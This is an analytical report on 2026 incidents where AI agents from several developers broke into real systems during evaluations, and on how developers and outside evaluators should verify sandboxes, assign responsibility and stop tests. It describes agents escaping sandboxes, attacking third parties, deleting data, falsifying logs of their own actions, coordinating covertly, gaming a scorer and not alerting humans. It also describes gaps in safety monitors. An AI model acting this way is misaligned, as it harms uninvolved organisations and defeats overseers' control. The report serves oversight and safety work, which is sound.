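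Several people could have noticed the mistake, though the published account doesn't say who made the decision. Whoever created the setting may have done nothing wrong, since Anthropic's own staff could have had good reasons to work without the filters. The person who applied it to the feedback platforms had the best chance of catching the mistake, because the people using those platforms came from outside vendors. To see the full problem, that person also needed to know that the setting turned off logging.

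The team that read the classifiers' flags could also have caught the problem. It received no flags from the platforms, which carried about 12 million exchanges a month. When Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, according to The Next Web, it marked 1,197 as high risk, or more than 100 a month. The original classifiers might have flagged a different number, but months without a flag from such busy platforms should have seemed strange. A weekly count of flags from each platform would have shown that they were missing.

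Some users were asking the questions that the classifiers were meant to block. Of the 1,197 transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to elicit harmful answers. These testers could have noticed that nothing stopped them, unless they assumed that someone had turned off the filters for them.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, could have found the gap while it was still open, but it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as The Next Web quotes the company. Most of the contractors and their employers could hardly have noticed the gap, because they had no way of knowing what the filters were supposed to do.

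Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither group of testers, along with 30 chosen at random from the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. It is more worried that similar gaps exist elsewhere, and has raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

A simple test could have exposed the fault in the first week. Someone with an ordinary contractor's account could have sent a request that the classifiers should block, then checked whether they blocked it and whether the log contained a flag. Before an agent test, an approver can ask for the same evidence from a request sent from the agent's side of the system.

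*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* contains other examples of old settings that nobody revisited. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent launched further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. thezvi quotes another admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had failed for several generations of models "without anyone noticing".

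### Whether review works

These failures lasted because people did not look. Anthropic's training environments offer evidence about what happens when they do.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its monitors and human reviewers could vet them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's private reasoning, which can teach the model to hide it. Anthropic traced this to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had accumulated over time.

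During its month-long freeze that April, Anthropic rebuilt the software and the review process, and began requiring environments to follow an agreed specification. It flagged over 10% of environments during the freeze. These were already in use, which suggests that the earlier review had missed many faults. The figure isn't the reviewers' error rate, because Anthropic does not say how many faulty environments they had caught before. It also excludes faults that nobody has found, and Anthropic concedes that some still slip through.

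To learn what such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. Because the training used a high concentration of bad environments, the results do not show how the faults affected Anthropic's released models.

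The human reviewers who wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms probably faced a common problem. If most alarms are false, a reviewer who dismisses them all will usually be right and will get through the queue. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could also require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a sample.

According to thezvi, the second-stage filter in Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, which leaves around 50 cases a week for people to read, but it also discards most of the real problems in two categories. A company that wants to catch more of these problems has to improve the filter or hire more readers.

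The best way to find out whether reviewers catch faults is to plant harmless ones in occasional setups, such as an undeclared route to a machine the company owns, and count how many the reviewer misses. If she misses four out of 20, her true miss rate is probably between 6% and 44%, so the company needs many trials to compare reviewers. It could still quickly discover that a review finds almost nothing.

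Someone has to test the monitors as well. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

### What surgical checklists achieved

Hospitals have much more experience of making people confirm a list of items before a risky procedure. In 2008, the World Health Organization developed a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to use at three points in an operation. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. The review says the checklist might help by ensuring that steps such as giving antibiotics are done on time, and by improving how the team communicates.

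Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals in eight cities before and after they introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the adoption of checklists across a whole province. Deaths fell only slightly, and complications hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. A later Scottish study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019), summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, had far more encouraging results.

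| Study | Setting | Death rate before and after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, about 7,700 patients | 1.5% and 0.8% | 47%, statistically significant |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 Ontario hospitals, about 216,000 operations | 0.71% and 0.65% | 8%, not significant |
| Ramsay and colleagues | All acute hospitals in Scotland, about 5.5 million patients | Reported as a trend | 36.6%, statistically significant |

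The Ontario data were compatible with about a fifth fewer deaths, and also with a slight increase, so they don't prove that checklists are useless. None of the three studies assigned hospitals to the checklist at random, so other changes could have caused the improvements. Scotland introduced its checklist as part of a national safety programme, and mortality fell fastest while hospitals were adopting it, by 0.069 percentage points a year compared with 0.019 afterwards. The effort surrounding the checklist may have done more to reduce deaths than the checklist itself.

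An AI company that only orders its teams to tick seven boxes could easily get a result like Ontario's. But it can also program a test not to run until the network probe has passed. Surgeons mostly can't enforce their checks this way, so a nurse can tick the box for antibiotics that nobody has given. Once software enforces the checks, the main reason to involve people is the conversation between the engineer and the reviewer, and reading the checklist aloud would waste that time.

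### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, as the earlier comparison of vetoes assumed, together they miss only 4%. But if both trust the same wrong document and each misses exactly the faults it conceals, together they still miss 20%.

Most pairs of reviewers will fall between missing faults independently and missing exactly the same ones. If each reviewer misses a share m of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m). With m at 20% and ρ at 0.5, that share is 12%, so the second reviewer reduces missed faults by half as much as an independent one would.

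The company can make two reviewers less likely to miss the same problems by giving them different evidence. One could study the specification and the prompt, while the other probes the network from inside the container without reading either. Both would write down their findings before comparing notes.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests why this might help. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from a real system. Human reviewers may differ, but a person who has just read that a sandbox is closed could well explain away a sign that it is open.

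### What software can check and what people must judge

Software should do the checks whose right answer the company can specify in advance. It can probe the network, compare the setup with the record, count the runs and enforce the expiry date. It can also replay stored solutions, confirm that the monitor is running, and check whether a fictional target's name matches a registered web address. It will do this as consistently on the 400th test as on the first. Anthropic already automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, and it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

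The test should not start until these checks have finished and passed. A check that crashes or sends no result should block the test, because on the feedback platforms a classifier's log was empty both when it found nothing and when it was switched off.

Some checks still require human judgment. Software can confirm that the package service hasn't changed since the review, but someone had to decide whether to allow it in the first place. A reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a serious attempt in the escape trial, and whether a strange alert is really a false alarm. The reviewer also has to notice when the list of checks no longer fits the test, for example because a new tool lets the agent send messages through a channel that the probe doesn't cover. The executive has to judge whether the result justifies the remaining risk.

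An automatic check will eventually block a test that everyone believes is safe, and someone will ask the infrastructure team to switch off the check. The team should send the request back to the reviewer who examined the setup and the executive who approved it, because switching off the check would change that setup.

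## Tests built or run by outside evaluators

In the example record, Marsh could probe the network because his employer owned the machines. If an outside evaluator ran the capture-the-flag test, Marsh would need the evaluator's permission, and Keller would be accepting the risk of a sandbox that her staff had neither built nor measured.

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during tests overseen by the same evaluator, Irregular. It is a security company in Tel Aviv with about 35 employees, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian news story that relays CNBC's reporting.

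### How Claude reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, all in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. The machines had internet access, contrary to Anthropic's instructions, because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

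In the most damaging incident, Irregular's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company instead and broke in. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

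In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company unrelated to the exercise, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In a third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

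Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, but could not immediately reach one of them. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

The first search missed a fourth incident, which took place in January in another exercise built by Irregular and brought the total to seven runs. After searching about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

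### How each company could rely on the other

The table traces the work from one company to the other.

| Step | Who did it | What could have caught the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent that it had no internet access | Anthropic | Asking Irregular to demonstrate this before the test |
| Naming the fictional target | Irregular | Searching for real domains with that name before each batch |
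| Building the network | Irregular | Probing it from inside the agent's container |
| Confirming that the network was sealed | Nobody, as far as the public accounts show | Giving the job to a named person |
| Watching the runs | Neither company closely enough to notice | An alarm on any connection to an outside address |
| Reading transcripts and logs afterwards | Both had the opportunity | A search for outside addresses in every run |

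Even the instructions seem to have come from two sources. Irregular says the instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses, while Anthropic says they never specified which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be right, because instructions can include a target's address without forbidding the agent to look elsewhere.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction attributing the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. That could describe two different failures. The companies may have disagreed, without realising it, about whether the sandbox was supposed to be closed, as the correction seems to suggest. Or both may have wanted it closed and Irregular failed to close it. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, seemed to mean this when he blamed human error and time pressure in November.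 He said the isolation controls had not been set up as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

A written specification signed by both companies would prevent the first failure but not the second. A network probe would catch either failure, as long as someone at each company saw the result.

Neither company has published the messages in which they agreed on the setup, but each could plausibly have relied on the other. Most of Anthropic's cyber tests run offline, and it tells the model so. A researcher there could have added the usual statement that the test was offline, assuming that Irregular had closed the network. Irregular believes that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so an engineer there could have found the access switched on and assumed that Anthropic had asked for it. Both assumptions would have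 been reasonable, and a phone call between the companies could have corrected either one.

The schedule left little time to decide whether to approve a test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says a round of testing typically takes 48 to 72 hours and includes thousands of simulations or more. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a trial run as long as the longest could take almost half of a 72-hour schedule before anyone read its transcript. Irregular says the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run, so a shorter trial might have missed it. A network probe, however, takes minutes and does not depend on what the agent does.

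Irregular also explains why it did not find the problem in its logs. An agent in a hacking test behaves like an attacker, so ordinary security tools flag much of its legitimate work. The incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Suppose one in 10,000 runs is bad, and a monitor catches 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Among 100,000 runs, it would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 would be real.

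This is a good defence of the people who read the logs, but a weaker one of how the companies monitored the test. In a sandbox that is supposed to be sealed, the companies could have applied a fixed rule against outside connections without judging whether an attack was legitimate.

### The disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI about a case involving an OpenAI model. OpenAI (2026) made the case public on 4 August. The model had also mistaken a real website for a fictional target with the same name. It exploited the website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

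The same week, Meta confirmed that one of its models had compromised an outside system. Meta had also learned of the incident from Irregular, and it promised to publish a full retrospective once it had established the facts.

Google, the last of the four AI companies to disclose, confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then said that all four disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

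Constantin argues that one faulty test environment points to a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers independently losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do. Because the incidents share a cause, they are weaker evidence that models can defeat good containment, but they are still evidence that models from four developers will attack an uninvolved third party when containment is missing.

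Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" in which the model helps a malicious employee get into a company's database. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. An unlucky company name can explain the Opus 4.7 runs and OpenAI's case, but not why Mythos 5 was able to reach a public software registry.

Most likely, one fault in the internet access controls affected several exercises, and Irregular's statement focuses on the one with the unlucky name. Irregular says that most of the issues it found came from internet access controls. A customer told only about that exercise might check its runs and not the others.

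Lahav said Irregular had fixed the fault the same day and called the repair "very straightforward." The companies had gone from January to July without noticing the fault.

### What changed when Anthropic blamed the model too

In July, Anthropic viewed the incidents as mainly an operational failure because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation in its reasoning. By September, the company had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

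It now sees two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Several times, when Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, it noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was simulated. When staff questioned the model afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

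The research model that stopped its attack also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because it continued the attack in most attempts when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript.

On the July reading, responsibility lies with whoever left the network open and whoever should have checked it. Irregular built the network, and both companies could have checked it. The September reading adds a failure that Irregular could hardly be responsible for, because only Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic had also already seen milder versions of the behaviour. For example, it had reported that Claude Mythos Preview once searched for users' credentials to complete a task.

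Anthropic therefore knew more than Irregular about how the models might behave once they found a way out. A developer that supplies a model without its filters should have to give the person who builds the evaluator's sandbox a page describing any such behaviour it has seen. A few paragraphs in a long public report are easy to miss, and the evaluator may be testing a version that has no public report.

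The new reading doesn't make Irregular less responsible, because the harm required both an open network and a reckless model. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

Irregular, by contrast, says the incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real domain was so poorly protected that most leading models could have exploited it. This argument is persuasive about capabilities but much less so about behaviour, since being able to break into a weak website is different from being willing to. Irregular itself reports that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

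### Four developers and one supplier

Developers go to firms such as Irregular because they do not want to evaluate their own work, and because few organisations can do such evaluations well. An industry executive quoted by Antena 3 lists Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few with the necessary skills.

To see how sharing an evaluator changes the risk, suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance per year of leaving a route open without noticing, and that such a fault affects all its customers.

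| | Four developers, four evaluators | Four developers, one evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of developers affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 19% | 5% |
| Chance that all four are affected | About 1 in 160,000 | 5% |

When developers share an evaluator, problems occur less often but affect all of them at once, so the average number of developers affected doesn't increase. Whether this is worse than using separate evaluators depends on what happens after a problem occurs.

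When developers share an outside evaluator, the same people can be harmed repeatedly. Irregular says models from several customers targeted the same real domain, so one website's owner faced attacks from more than one of the most capable AI systems. Developers can also lose access to testing at the same time. Irregular paused the affected evaluations after the discovery, and a developer that needed a result that week would have had few alternatives. Clean results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because four developers reporting no problems on the same platform provide something closer to one reassuring observation than four.

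An evaluator that serves several developers is also a more attractive target. METR reported that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Keys to four developers' unreleased models, with the filters off, would be far more valuable than the stolen key.

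Sharing an evaluator also has the advantage that one discovery can warn everybody. Anthropic's search led to Irregular's message to OpenAI within a week. The evaluator is also more likely than any one customer to notice a rare fault. If a break-in happens once in 10,000 runs and four developers each commission 5,000 runs, each developer has a 39% chance of at least one break-in in its own runs, while the evaluator has an 86% chance across all 20,000.

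That advantage depends on whether the evaluator is allowed to review transcripts from all its customers and warn one customer about what it found in another's. A developer that insists on complete secrecy gives up much of the benefit of an experienced evaluator.

### What a contract should settle

OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring, stopping and notification. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, and for checking the setup again before each run. These plans could fail in the same way as the original tests unless the contract assigns each job to one of the companies. The following terms are suggestions based on what went wrong.

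| Question | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Who verifies the setup? | The evaluator builds the sandbox, and an engineer from the developer probes it before each batch. Both keep the result. |
| Who approves the test? | One named person at each company. The test starts only if both sign. |
| Who watches? | The evaluator, during every run. The developer's duty engineer receives the same alerts. |
| Who may stop it? | Either company, without the other's consent. |
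| Who tells the victims? | The company that holds the transcripts, within a day of confirming an intrusion. The other supplies whatever evidence it has. |
| How long do records last? | Two years for configuration records, network logs and transcripts. |
| What if a fault comes to light later? | The evaluator tells every customer whose runs used the faulty setup, and identifies those runs on request. |

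On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for highly capable AI. They recommend clear instructions about scope, a strict list of permitted network connections where possible, and a fast way to stop an agent. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should also assess the risks before a test and begin only when their leadership is satisfied.

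This advice is harder to follow when two organisations run a test together, because each one's leadership could assume that only the other's needs to be satisfied. The agencies also define an incident partly by the limits "the operator" has imposed on the agent, but they do not explain who the operator is when one company supplies the model and another runs the machines. The contract should name the operator, and requiring a signature from each company would prevent either from treating the other's approval as its own.

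Responsibility for telling victims should also be assigned. Anthropic says it contacted the affected organisations itself. OpenAI and Irregular say the affected parties were told but don't make clear who told them. If several developers' models attack the same website, its owner could receive several messages or none. The company with the transcripts is best placed to notify the owner because it can explain what the agent took or changed. The agencies also recommend a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents, which would help an owner who notices the intrusion first.

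Evaluators also have to tell developers promptly about unusual activity. The UK AI Security Institute detected the unusual activity on 28 July, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access, and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI says it learned six days later, on 3 August, that its model was involved. A full investigation may reasonably take that long, but a one-line warning on the first day would let a developer check whether the same model was misbehaving elsewhere.

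Keeping records for two years allows for incidents that are discovered late. The January incident came to light in August, about seven months later, and a company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would never have found it. However, these transcripts can contain stolen passwords and personal data. The companies could keep full transcripts under tight control and remove the victims' data once investigators no longer need it. The configuration record contains nothing as sensitive, takes up almost no space, and could be kept for longer.

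### The right to learn about an old fault

An ordinary contract for security testing requires the tester to tell a customer if something goes wrong in that customer's test. SC Media's commentator argues that this is too narrow when customers share infrastructure. He says an evaluator that finds a material defect during one customer's test should have to tell every other customer whose runs used the same configuration, but need not report every bug.

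He would also let a customer ask which of its past runs used the faulty setup. This clause would give the evaluator a reason to keep a dated record of every run, which he also calls for. Large AI developers may get such answers anyway because they have close relations with the evaluator, but a small company that buys the same test probably would not.

The contract also has to keep confidentiality from preventing disclosure of incidents. When a reporter asked Irregular on 7 August whether any customers besides the three known ones had experienced the problem, it declined to answer (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Irregular told all the relevant developers in late July, as it later said, it already knew about Google when the reporter asked. The public found out six weeks after the question.

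Irregular says it timed its statement to follow its customers' comments, out of respect for their processes. A supplier can hardly announce a customer's accident without permission, but the delay helped the developers more than it helped anyone trying to judge how widespread the problem was. The US agencies recommend sharing details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An evaluator's contract could let it disclose immediately how many customers a fault has affected, without naming them.

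### Final responsibility and the evaluator's independence

There is a strong case for making the developer responsible for the whole test, even when it runs on someone else's machines. The developer decides to hand over a model without its filters, knows the most about how the model behaves, and wants the result. It also has far more money and staff than a firm of 35 people. If a developer could hand over responsibility along with the model, it would have a reason to choose the cheapest evaluator and ask few questions. Anthropic has accepted something close to this view, saying it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

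A company that is responsible for a test will want to control it, and an evaluator under the company's control may fail to find what the company would rather not know. Developers already have considerable power over evaluators. For example, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

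Developers can also control what an evaluator publishes. Two reviews that METR carried out at Anthropic show how much this can vary:

- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explained that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and their conclusions did not change.
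- In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts.

Letting a developer choose an outside evaluator's questions or edit the report does not make the sandbox safer. The developer needs to know that its model cannot reach people outside the test, but it can find this out without either power. Their contract can therefore give the developer a say over containment and leave the rest to the evaluator.

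Checking a setup may reveal the test, and a developer that sees the questions in advance could train its model to do well on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an organisation that audits AI systems, tried to avoid this with Google. AVERI tested Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, while Google kept the model's inner workings hidden from AVERI. The two sides used hardware that can prove which software it is running, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results. The arrangement still required some trust in Google, and a set of prompts is easier to conceal than a network in which an agent works for 30 hours.

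For an agent test, the developer's engineer could probe the container before the evaluator loads the exercise, to learn which addresses it can reach without seeing the task. The software would then have to block any change to the network when the exercise is loaded. Some checks require seeing the task, such as whether the agent can solve it and whether a fictional company in it shares its name with a real one. A second person at the evaluator could do these checks and sign for them.

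Alternatively, the developer can run the test and have outside evaluators review it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran a costly test of how dangerous an attacker could make them, and invited outside assessors to review its methods and results. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the assessors did not need to repeat the work. Under this arrangement, the developer controls the whole setup and does not have to share an unfiltered model. The assessors can recommend improvements, but they are judging a test that the developer designed. This seems a good choice for the most dangerous or expensive tests, provided that evaluators run enough other tests themselves to surprise the developer occasionally.

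When the evaluator runs the test, the developer should be responsible for supplying the model and confirming that the sandbox can contain it. The evaluator should be responsible for building the sandbox as agreed, for the task, and for how it conducts the runs. If a government institute chooses to give agents open internet access, it should be responsible for that choice, since no developer made it. The developer can still refuse to supply an unfiltered model for such a test.

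A developer could misuse that power by citing a containment problem whenever it wanted to keep an evaluator out. To make this harder, the contract should require the developer to describe the specific defect in writing, and should allow the evaluator to say publicly that it was refused. If the evaluator fixed the defect and the developer still refused, outsiders could see that containment was not the only reason.

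## Who can stop a running test and who lets it restart

In the example record, Keller's signature allows 2,000 runs over about two weeks. During that time the agents may do things that neither she nor Marsh foresaw. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI soon after the Hugging Face intrusion for relying on an assessment from the start of the test. He said a long task can create new risks as it proceeds, so each change should prompt a fresh look at whether the task should continue.

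Keller can't hold a meeting every time an agent tries something new, but her company can give someone stop authority, the power to halt a running test without anyone else's consent. It can also decide who may restart the test. OpenAI's staff had reasons to stop the agents in May, June and early July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Late May: one team sees agents on the internet

During training runs in May, agents that lacked files they needed began leaving notes for one another in OpenAI's internal package service. On 26 May, some of them used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access.

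OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, so it is unclear whether anyone on the team could have stopped a training run. When responders dealt with a much more serious problem in July, the leaders in charge still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

The May sighting may have looked minor because the agents were seeking ordinary things, such as a protein database file, and no outsider had complained. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which makes it easy for each team to assume that another team is responsible.

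Stopping the training could have changed the model as well as the sandbox. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing their surroundings in ways the company had not intended. This probing increased during one of the training runs for the model that led the July attack.

### 27 June: on-call staff let the test continue

On 26 June, agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

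These responders knew more than the team in May because they had connected the agents' communication to an attack on internal systems. They do not seem to have known about the administrator rights, which other responders discovered on 5 July.

OpenAI does not explain the advice. In a hacking test, a network scan can look like part of the agent's task. It is also unclear whom the on-call staff advised and whether they could have stopped the evaluation themselves. Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened an inquiry, called the failure to take more drastic action "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

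Eight days later, the leaders handling the next alert still did not know about the message board. If the responders had attached their findings to the evaluation's record, anyone investigating that evaluation would have seen them.

### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They had the power to take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials, and they quickly did both. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

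The repair closed the routes the responders knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which might have reassured anyone deciding whether to restart the test. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through the service again.

Whoever approved the restart needed to ask why the agents had attacked the service. The May team and the June responders each knew part of the answer, and the evaluation's owner could have supplied another part by counting the tasks that no model had solved. The main model had also trained while the message board and the internet route existed, and rebuilding the service could not undo anything the model had learned from them.

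### 8 to 19 July: Hugging Face stops the attack

After the restart, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

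Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they did not cover these evaluations. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July.

A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR thinks an unexpected outside process killed them but does not know why. The biggest interruption to the attack before Hugging Face acted may therefore have had a cause unrelated to the attack.

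Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led responders to the agents, and the responders began stopping the evaluations. This was 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the package service. On 20 July the responders found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face.

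OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July but took longer to stop all the related work. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on 25 July it halted training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had missed. The authority to stop a test is of little use unless whoever holds it has a current list of what is running and a way to stop all of it.

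The agents also must not have access to the control that stops a test. OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Why 198 unsolved tasks matter to the test's owner

ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents were working on, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Its owner was in the best position to know about the unsolved tasks. A responder who sees a network scan cannot tell whether it came from an agent stuck on one of them unless someone gives her a list of those tasks.

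The problem may be larger than 198 tasks. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. If the estimate is right, models may have solved 70 or more tasks by forbidden means. OpenAI's scoring would not have detected this, because it did not check how an agent obtained the answer. The owner therefore had reason to doubt the test's results as well as its safety.

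The test should keep some unsolved tasks, because it is partly meant to show whether a stronger model can solve what earlier models could not. Once someone has shown that a permitted solution exists, the owner can run those tasks separately, with few runs and short time limits. OpenAI instead let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

OpenAI learned little about hacking ability from many of those long runs. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They carried on because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the answer properly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that this further effort did not improve their scores. OpenAI is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken.

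### What the outside investigators could examine

METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Even so, when deciding whether to stop a test, a responder would be wise to check the transcript against a network log kept outside the agent's container.

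She also can't count on an agent to raise the alarm. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

The agents developed their own rules for holds and vetoes. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. A company makes the same mistake if it lets a test continue whenever nobody answers an alert.

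Three researchers did this work over six days at OpenAI. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period they reviewed as 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later.

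The agreed questions were about the agents, so the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. They therefore did not examine the decision of 27 June or the judgement behind the restart on 7 July, though both fell within the window. Almost everything the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report omits the prompt it gave the agents and the messages they wrote to one another, though OpenAI quoted some of those messages in a blog post the same day. Platformer notes that OpenAI says little about 13 to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. That period was outside METR's window.

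According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a fuller investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved and interview staff. METR spoke to nine researchers at OpenAI but could not run the main model. To judge how OpenAI used its power to stop tests, an investigator would also need to interview the staff who were on call on 27 June and whoever approved the restart.

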